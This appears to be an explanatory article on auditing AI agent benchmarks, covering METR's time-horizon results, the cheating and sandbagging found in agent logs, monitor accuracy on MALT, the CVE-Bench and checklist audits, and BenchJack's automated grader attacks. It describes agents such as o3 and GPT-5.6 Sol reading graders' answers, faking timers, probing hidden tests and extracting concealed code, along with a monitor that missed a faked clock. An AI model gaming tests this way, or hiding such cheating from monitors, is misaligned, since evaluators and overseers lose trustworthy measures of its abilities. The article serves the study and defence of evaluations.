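Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at each of five task lengths. It passes 10 of the 1-hour attempts, 9 of the 2-hour attempts, 8 of the 4-hour attempts and 5 of the 8-hour attempts. It also appears to pass 8 of the 16-hour attempts, but the logs show that it cheated in six of those. Fitting the curve three ways gives:

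| Treatment of the six cheating runs | Passes at 16 hours | Overall pass rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 2 of 10 | 68% | 8 hours |
| Dropped | 2 of 4 | 77% | 10 hours |
| Counted as passes | 8 of 10 | 80% | 29 hours |

Counting the six runs as passes adds 12 points to the pass rate but more than triples the time horizon. The agent no longer seems to get much worse as tasks get longer, so the curve flattens and reaches 50% well beyond the longest task. If reviewers caught only three of the six, the time horizon would be 12 hours.

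METR's real tests are vulnerable to this because they contain few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It now warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The earlier set had even fewer long tasks. According to the blog post *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on tasks of two to four hours was based on only six samples, most of them from hacking contests.

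### From a flag to a new score

A full evaluation produces about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and agree on any changes to the scores.

Unusually high scores are another signal, but only on some tasks. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, has open-ended scores, so an impossibly good result stands out. Most of METR's other tasks come from HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. Many HCAST runs are scored only as pass or fail, so a run that passes by cheating gets the same score as one that passes honestly.

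Reviewers need the task's instructions, the agent's actions and often its code. Some cases are easy to judge because the agent describes what it is doing. In others, only someone who knows the task well can tell a clever optimisation from a trick. An early version of METR's monitor helped by pointing to the step that looked like cheating and estimating the probability that the agent had cheated on purpose.

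METR changes a pass to a failure if the agent clearly cheated and the cheating made the attempt look successful. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment as cheating, along with any strategy the task disallows. If an attempt to cheat fails, the score usually doesn't need to change, because the run has already failed.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025 and reported a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, counting cheating runs as failures. Counting them as passes would have raised the estimate to 3 hours 50 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

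### Cheating from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) described how OpenAI's o3 had cheated on its tasks. One task was to write a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned that. The program also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another run, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that any answer would match.

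METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and about 30% of its RE-Bench runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because agents could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted them to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

Adding rules to the prompt had almost no effect on o3's cheating in one RE-Bench task. METR tried four additions to the task's instructions, with 20 attempts for each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts. Yet when METR showed o3 one of its plans and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Rules did reduce cheating in the later Cybench tests, which covered far more models and tasks, so one model's behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how well rules work in general.

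By 2026, agents were cheating on the long tasks that matter most to the time horizon. METR's Frontier Risk Report, published that May, covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the share of apparently successful long-task runs in which the agent hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. An outside summary of the full report puts this share at 16% or more for tasks that take people over eight hours. The figure isn't directly comparable with o3's 0.7%, which was a share of all runs, including failures and short tasks.

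A month later, METR (2026) could not get a usable result from its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol because of cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the agent hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

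| Treatment of cheating runs | GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as passes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Even the comparison with other models depends on which figure is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Either of the other figures would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

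#### Why no treatment is neutral

Counting a cheating run as a failure assumes that the agent could not have done the task honestly, which is often wrong. On SWE-bench Pro and Cybench, agents looked up many solutions that they could have worked out themselves. The 11.3-hour time horizon may therefore understate the agent's ability, though it fairly reflects how often the agent finishes tasks within the rules.

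Dropping the runs can also bias the results. If agents mostly cheat when they are stuck, most of the dropped runs would have failed, and the remaining runs make the agent look too good. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping runs also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

Counting the runs as passes gives credit for a skill that the human times don't measure, because METR timed people who did the work.

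A better estimate would come from closing each loophole and running the task again, as Luo and colleagues did with three tasks. METR instead used the long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable for a decision about risk, but the time-horizon test contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication. METR says that this review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change METR's conclusions.

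### Why surprising failures need reading

Evaluators who look only for cheating can lower scores but not raise them, and they will miss every case in which the agent did the work but the grader or task was at fault. Kirgis and colleagues cite a scoring bug in HCAST that understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. A cheating monitor would not have flagged the affected runs because they looked like ordinary failures.

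When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its staff read many of the failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found seven problematic tasks, which were ambiguous or required something the agent didn't have. Leaving these out raised the time horizon by 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR calls this procedure highly biased because staff examined only failures. The search for faulty tasks on τ-bench was also limited to failures.

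Removing the faulty tasks raised GPT-5's result by about as much as the other latest model's, so those tasks did not change how the two compared. Cheating is more likely to distort comparisons, because some models cheat far more than others.

A failed run is worth reading if the agent usually passes easier and harder tasks of the same kind, if a weaker model passed the same task, or if the agent's work passed its own tests but failed the grader's. Evaluators should also read a few failed runs at random, because if a grader is wrong about every model, no result will look unusual. When METR revised its task set, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

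Reviewers can't find mistakes in the later analysis by reading logs. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it fitted the curves, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

### How many runs to read

Suppose an evaluation has 500 runs, 10 of which are bad, and a reviewer reads 50 at random. The reviewer misses all 10 only if every one of them is among the 450 unread runs. The chance of this is:

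(450/500) × (449/499) × … × (441/491) ≈ 0.35

On average, the sample contains one of the ten bad runs, but about 35% of the time it contains none. The reviewer would have to read about 130 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run.

A clean sample still sets a limit on how many bad runs there could be. If a share p of all runs is bad, the chance of seeing none in n random runs is about (1 − p)^n. The largest share that would still produce a clean sample at least 5% of the time is:

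p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 50 clean runs, the upper bound is about 6%, or 30 of the 500. (The exact figure is 27, because the sample is a tenth of the total.) In the example at the start of this section, three unearned passes in 50 runs, also 6%, raised the time horizon from 8 hours to 12. A random check of 50 runs therefore can't rule out an error large enough to matter.

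The bound also holds only if reviewers recognise every bad run they read. If they recognise only 80% of those runs, the bound rises from about 6% to 7%.

Reviewers find more bad runs for the same effort when they target suspicious ones. If 40 of the 500 runs are passes on the longest tasks, a reviewer can read all 40. That is fewer than in the random sample, and these runs affect the result most. But targeted review gives little information about the runs that nobody selected. If 10 of the 40 are bad, the evaluator can't conclude that a quarter of all runs are bad, or that the other 460 are fine.

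The two approaches work best together, with reviewers reading every flagged run and a random sample of the rest. METR and OpenAI tried this on a small scale in 2025. METR wrote a classifier to detect reasoning about cheating, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. OpenAI then shared the 15 highest-scoring cases and 10 random cases from the rest. The flagged cases contained such reasoning. The random sample was too small to show much about what the classifier had missed. Even if all 10 were clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed cases among the rest would be 26%.

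#### Using two searches to estimate what both missed

METR used two methods to search for cheating in the same RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet: checking high scores and using a monitor. Both methods found the same two cases. Only the monitor found another two, and only the score check found one more.

The high scores led to three cases and the monitor to four, with two in common. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of animal populations. If the two methods were independent, the estimated total would be 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the five cases METR found. The estimate is rough because there are so few cases, and it is probably too low because both methods find blatant cheating more easily than subtle cheating. METR warned that its counts could be significant underestimates.

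### How well detectors work

To test its monitors, METR (2025) assembled MALT, a collection of 10,919 logs from 21 models on 403 tasks. It includes 103 logs in which agents cheated without being told to, and 1,014 that people had checked and found harmless. Another 1,505 come from agents that METR prompted to misbehave, mostly in ways that resemble sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR assumed that the remaining 8,229 or so were harmless, but estimates that 6% of those labels, almost 500, are wrong. It therefore tested the monitors only on logs that people had reviewed.

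METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. If 20 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, such a monitor would flag about 17 of them, along with 49 harmless runs. Reviewers would have to read 66 logs, about three-quarters of them false alarms, but 66 logs chosen at random would include only one or two of the cheating runs.

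The monitor detected cheating about as well when it couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, though METR had few examples to test this on. Cheating usually leaves traces in the code, but sandbagging may not, and monitors did worse at detecting it without the reasoning. An agent that deliberately imitates a weaker model can produce a log that looks normal, so evaluators may have to look for odd patterns across many tasks instead.

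Monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one run, an agent asked to make a program faster changed the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. The agent called this a "performance trick" in a code comment. The monitor, based on o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and praised the agent's legitimate optimisations.

The 87% figure may not hold for new models. METR found the natural examples through high scores, keyword searches and earlier monitors, so MALT contains few cases that those methods overlook. The sandbagging examples all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet acting on instructions, and METR then used another model to remove mentions of the instructions from Claude's reasoning. METR considers many of these examples too obvious and says that good results on MALT are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks.

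### Reviewers' own errors

People provide these labels, and they don't always agree on what counts as cheating. In many runs of one coding task, o3 wrote programs to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted this as cheating because it looked like a habit learned in training, but says the label is debatable. On another task, agents used operations that the instructions had banned. METR left that task out of its 2025 figures because it couldn't tell whether the agents had broken the rule deliberately or forgotten it. NIST's reasoning implies that the motive shouldn't affect the score.

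Expectations can affect reviewers too. They may keep looking for a fault when a result is far above the trend, but check less when it fits. METR cited GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's fit with the trend as a reason to trust its result. This is sensible as one check among several, but if evaluators check unexpected results more closely, the trend will seem smoother than it is.

Evaluators can reduce this bias by setting the rules for flagging runs before they see any scores and applying them equally to every model. They can hide the model's name from reviewers, as they would when validating a judge. They can also publish the result under each treatment of the flagged runs, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

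METR says its runs should in theory finish in about a day, but the whole process, including repairs and review, takes at least one to two weeks. AISI faces the same delay when it checks its hacking results by hand.

Many logs are also too long to read in full. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute, and METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt. People therefore read the passages that a monitor selects, so they depend on its selection even when they make the final decision, as METR's researchers did in their investigation at OpenAI. The monitors tested on MALT read each log in pieces, with the first five messages repeated for context. This makes long logs manageable, but if an agent finds a hidden file in one piece and uses its contents in another, a monitor may miss the connection.

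Reviewers may also find cheating harder to recognise as agents improve. METR was partly reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI had not trained the model to conceal it. If a later model shows much less cheating, METR would want evidence that the model had stopped cheating rather than become better at avoiding detection. METR says an evaluation before release can't provide that evidence, because gathering it would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

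## CVE-Bench: auditing a benchmark and reporting its flaws

METR finds most of its faulty tasks by reading runs that look odd. An auditor can also check a benchmark's tasks and graders directly against a list of known problems. The CVE-Bench team did this in 2025 with its own benchmark, which tests whether agents can break into web applications, and found that some failed attacks had been graded as passes.

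*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) has 40 tasks built from critical vulnerabilities listed in a US government database. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. Each task runs a copy of a vulnerable application in isolated containers. In the one-day setting, the agent gets a short description of the vulnerability, and in the zero-day setting it has to find one itself. Setting up each application and reproducing a working attack took 5 to 24 hours.

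### Eight ways to pass

A Cybench task ends with a flag, but a real attack can do many kinds of damage, so CVE-Bench accepts any of eight outcomes: crashing the site, reading its files, creating a file, reading the database, changing the database, logging in as administrator, raising an ordinary user's privileges, or making the site contact a forbidden server. Each application has its own grader, which checks for every outcome that applies, so an agent can pass by fooling any one of these checks.

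The graders run in the same containers as the applications, so an attack can also disrupt the grading. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) reports that the harness records a crashed grader as a failed attack, which would make scores too low. Bulanek's company sells security testing, which is a possible conflict of interest.

Because CVE-Bench accepts any outcome, a pass shows that the agent can compromise the application, but not necessarily through the flaw the task is named after. In one task, an agent that had a description of a flaw in a payroll program passed by exploiting an easier flaw in the login form. It would have failed under ExploitGym's rules, which require agents to exploit the specified vulnerability.

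### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues used a checklist of 43 checks in three parts for the audit. Of the outcome checks, only those that match a benchmark's type of grading apply to it.

| Part | Checks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | 10 | Clear leftover data between runs; keep the answers out of the agent's reach; provide a program that solves every task; investigate odd results in trial runs |
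| Outcome validity | 20 | Don't reward an agent for listing every possible answer; measure how often a judge agrees with people; test unusual inputs; check for unwanted changes as well as the intended one |
| Reporting | 13 | Say which ability the benchmark measures; estimate the effect of known flaws; give margins of error; report scores for people and for an agent that does nothing |

To compile it, the researchers studied 17 agent benchmarks, chosen from prize winners and from those in eight AI companies' model announcements between January 2024 and March 2025. They combined their findings with published reports of faults, guidance on software testing and their own experience of building benchmarks.

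### What the audit changed

In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two main repairs. The first changes the grading of attacks that extract data by making a database pause and timing its replies. The old grader searched the database's log for a pause command, so it passed attempts in which the database never ran the command. The new grader requires the agent to extract specific data. The second repair restricts the forbidden server to traffic from the application. The team made this change after discovering that an agent based on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been hard for it because the agent was contacting the server directly instead of making the application do so.

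The team compared agents' success rates before and after each repair. The first repair lowered them by up to 32.5 percentage points and the second by up to 10. The checklist paper's headline claim, that the audit reduced overestimation by 33%, is the 32.5-point figure rounded up.

The old grader clearly passed attacks that had not worked, but how much this inflated scores is less certain. "Up to" refers to the largest drop, not the average. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. A drop of 32.5 points is 13 of the 40 tasks, yet the team says the repair affected only nine. The second repair affected three tasks, but a drop of 10 points is four. The agents in the original paper had exploited at most a quarter of the vulnerabilities, so the 32.5-point drop can't come from those results. Some of that drop may also reflect a harder task, since an agent that made the database pause but extracted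 nothing would have passed before and now fails.

The team also fixed smaller flaws: two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and one had left the administrator's page open to anyone. The containers now generate their secrets at run time, so a model can't have memorised them.

Each revision makes older scores harder to compare. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on hacking agents, version 2.1 replaced the arbitrary file upload grading criterion with running code on the server. The paper also lists a 90% score for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 of the 40 tasks in version 1.0. That score shouldn't be ranked with results from version 2.1, and the version number alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had corrected the graders itself.

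### Ten benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks, giving each one point for every check it satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and none met every reporting standard. Only MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, reported statistical significance, and only GAIA, a test of general assistants, reported a score for a trivial agent. The do-nothing score on τ-bench went unnoticed because τ-bench did not report a trivial agent's score.

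The paper also states that 80% of the benchmarks fail to acknowledge their weaknesses, but its item scores support a weaker claim. Four of the ten benchmarks got no point for discussing the effects of their flaws, and seven got none for measuring those effects. Eight did not explain how to interpret the scores in light of the flaws, and the 80% figure probably comes from this item.

KernelBench had the largest measured fault in grading code. Its grader ran each program on random numbers, but some tasks have the same answer whatever the numbers are. One asks for the average of a list after a step that makes the list sum to 1. That average depends only on the list's length, so a program that ignores the numbers can pass. To measure the effect, the researchers gave o3-mini a sample of programs written by another team's AI system and had it look for flaws and write tests to expose them. They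 checked the tests by hand, then ran them on all of that system's programs. The share of correct programs was 31 percentage points lower than under KernelBench's original tests.

This figure applies to one system's programs, and another agent might make fewer such mistakes. It also depends on what counts as correct, because some of the new tests used data of a different shape from the benchmark's. A program that fails on data of a new shape is wrong only if the task calls for a general solution.

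### What a checklist misses

SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and τ-bench got full marks for task validity, but researchers have since documented serious faults in all three. SWE-bench Verified had fixes in its commit history, Cybench had solutions online and a flag in a configuration file, and about half of τ-bench's airline tasks were faulty. The auditors had given τ-bench points for verified answers and solvable tasks because its paper described a manual check. Auditors who rely on a benchmark's own documentation can confirm that someone looked for faults, but they can't tell whether that person found them all.

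Scoring also involves judgement, and the auditors were not always consistent. They fault WebArena in the paper's main text for using a judge without validating it, but give it the point for validation in the appendix. The paper and the later post on CVE-Bench assign the same two flaws to different checks. τ-bench's full marks are also odd, because the paper uses its do-nothing problem as a leading example of poor task validity.

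The total number of points a benchmark earns in an audit can hide how serious a flaw is. SWE-Lancer passed eight of the ten task-validity checks, even though an agent could score 100% on it without doing any of the work. The list of failed checks is therefore more useful than the total.

The auditors were also not fully independent. Andy Zhang, who co-wrote the checklist, led the work on Cybench, the only benchmark with full marks for both kinds of validity. Auditors may also be biased against a rival's benchmark. The paper gives a reason for nearly every score, so readers can check for bias in either direction.

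### Automated attacks on benchmarks

A checklist takes skilled people many hours per benchmark, and they have to repeat the work whenever the benchmark changes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated it. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, list the flaws, and then build an attack that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The attack must go through the benchmark's official program and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run. The researchers, at UC Berkeley, classify the flaws by cause:

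| Flaw class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with grading |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution |
| Code execution in the grader | The grader runs code or data that the agent supplied |
| Judge manipulation | Text in the agent's work can act as instructions to the judge |
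| Weak string matching | The right keywords earn credit without the right answer |
| Gaps in grading logic | An easier or incomplete result earns full credit |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader believes results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access it doesn't need, such as administrator rights |

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks covering software engineering, websites, desktop computing and command-line work. It built a working attack on each benchmark and reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. The ten included SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, where the checklist's auditors had reported no vulnerabilities.

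Wang and colleagues then alternated attacks with repairs on four benchmarks that had no fatal design flaws. The share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by cheating fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on WebArena and OSWorld it fell to zero within three rounds. The repaired benchmarks may still have exploits that BenchJack didn't find. When Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task, the recorded shortcut stopped working but a new agent found another. Evaluators should therefore test repairs with a different attacker. They should also run honest agents to check that valid solutions still pass.

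*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examined the graders of nine benchmarks and found that only ComtradeBench's checked the form of a submission without checking whether its contents were true. But a grader that checks the contents can still be vulnerable to attack, as SWE-bench Verified's is.

### What a flaw shows about past scores

An attack that scores 100% shows how far a score could be wrong, but it doesn't show that any published score is wrong, because the agents behind those scores may never have used the flaw. Wang and colleagues make exploiting such flaws sound more common than the evidence suggests. They cite METR as finding that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheat in more than 30% of runs, but METR found a rate that high for o3 only on RE-Bench. On METR's broader set of tasks, o3's rate was 0.7%.

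Someone has to search the logs to find out whether a flaw affected a score. Even if the logs show that a model exploited the flaw, what it would have scored otherwise remains uncertain. Wang and colleagues mention a coding model, IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the commit history. Without copying, it would have scored between about 61%, if it could have solved none of those tasks, and 81.4%, if it could have solved them all.

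Rerunning the tasks without the shortcut would narrow that range. Shao and colleagues made this kind of comparison for five cases with a confirmed shortcut, and report that the shortcuts had raised scores by 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest increase was on a set of science questions, where the researchers removed access to the answers. They don't apply these figures to whole benchmarks because they measured only cases where they knew the shortcut worked. If nobody kept the logs and the model is no longer available, the old score remains unverified.

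#### Adjusting a score for known errors

Zhu and colleagues also recommend estimating how much a known flaw affects the results. Their worked example is BIRD, which tests whether agents can turn questions into database queries and in which 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. With e as that error rate and p as the reported score, they estimate the true score as:

e + (1 − 2e) × p

The formula adjusts a reported score of 60% to 57.7%. It assumes that wrong verdicts are equally common among passes and failures, which is unlikely here. A wrong reference query will fail many correct answers, but it will pass a wrong answer only if the agent makes a matching mistake. If no agent could pass the faulty tasks, a score of 60% overall would mean 68% on the sound ones. The adjustment can therefore move a score in the wrong direction, and before using it, evaluators need to know whether most errors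 are wrongful passes or wrongful failures.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Outsiders can make these checks only if they know what the evaluator ran. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two scores for the same model on SWE-bench Verified that differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which one to cite.

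They scored twelve papers that introduced benchmarks on how fully each described the benchmark's version, the agent's set-up, the model's settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. Each field got 0, 0.5 or 1. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for the four older papers on fixed-question tests. None of the eight gave the cost of running the agents, and none identified the exact copy of the environment. Several gave only a label that its owner can later attach to different software.

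The agent papers were scored on an extra field, the agent's set-up, which didn't apply to the older tests. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that this partly explains the agent papers' lower scores, but by their own scores, removing the field lowers the agent average to about 0.36.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and twelve papers are too few to represent the field. For two of the agent benchmarks, the scorer read only the abstract and the project's public code page because a web version of the paper failed to load. Leaving these two out raises the agent average only to 0.40. The scores cover the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not the results companies have since reported on them. SWE-bench, for instance, scored 0.20 partly because its first paper tested models without an agent scaffold.

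#### What a result should disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template, which a harness can fill in automatically after each run, covers the first five rows below. The last two rows come from the checklist and from the log reviews that have corrected other benchmarks' scores.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version, tasks included and version of the grader |
| Set-up | Scaffold, instructions, tools, internet access, limits and exact copy of the environment |
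| Model | Exact name, settings, attempts per task and date of the run |
| Cost | Tokens, time and money |
| Failures | Numbers of refusals, tool errors, timeouts and wrong results |
| Audit | Who or what read the logs, how many, what they found and how it changed the score |
| Interpretation | Margin of error, simple baselines, known flaws and conclusions the score doesn't support |

The audit row matters because a fully disclosed result can still be invalid. An evaluator could complete every field of the original template for a run in which the agent copied all its answers. The last row is adapted from the "validity cards" in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, which list ways to misread a score. One example is treating a ranking of models from a single scaffold as a general ranking.

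Benchmarks also need a record of their changes. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 faults in Terminal-Bench 2, and 12 of them had appeared after release as outside software changed. They want each repaired version to have a number and a public list of changes.

### Audit trails and published logs

Ganhotra would go further and require every leaderboard to have an audit trail, meaning records that let an outsider trace a score back to individual runs and verdicts. Leaderboards could start without waiting for the companies to agree. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that leaderboards accept a completed template with each entry, show which fields are missing, and group entries that used the same scaffold. Terminal-Bench already requires a log for every passing run.

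A strict rule would exclude companies that won't reveal how their agents work, and these companies often have the best models. Listing their scores separately as unverified would keep the information without treating it as equal to verified results. Submitters' records can also be incomplete, so a leaderboard that runs the agents itself provides better evidence.

Full logs are the most useful part of a trail and the riskiest to publish. They contain the tasks and often the solutions, which later models can learn in training or find online. CVE-Bench's run-time secrets offer only partial protection, because a log of a successful attack still shows the method. Publishing logs of hacking tests could also help real attackers. Companies have a commercial reason for caution as well, because logs can reveal their instructions to the model, the scaffold's design and the model's reasoning.

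None of this justifies withholding everything. Per-task results, audit verdicts and the number of corrected scores reveal little that a competitor could use. Evaluators can give full logs to outside reviewers under an agreement, or publish them in encrypted form as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does, and release them openly once the tasks are retired. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's template accepts a digital fingerprint in place of confidential instructions, which shows whether two runs used the same text without revealing it. Evaluators could also publish a fingerprint of the logs with the score, so that later auditors could tell whether anyone had altered the logs since.
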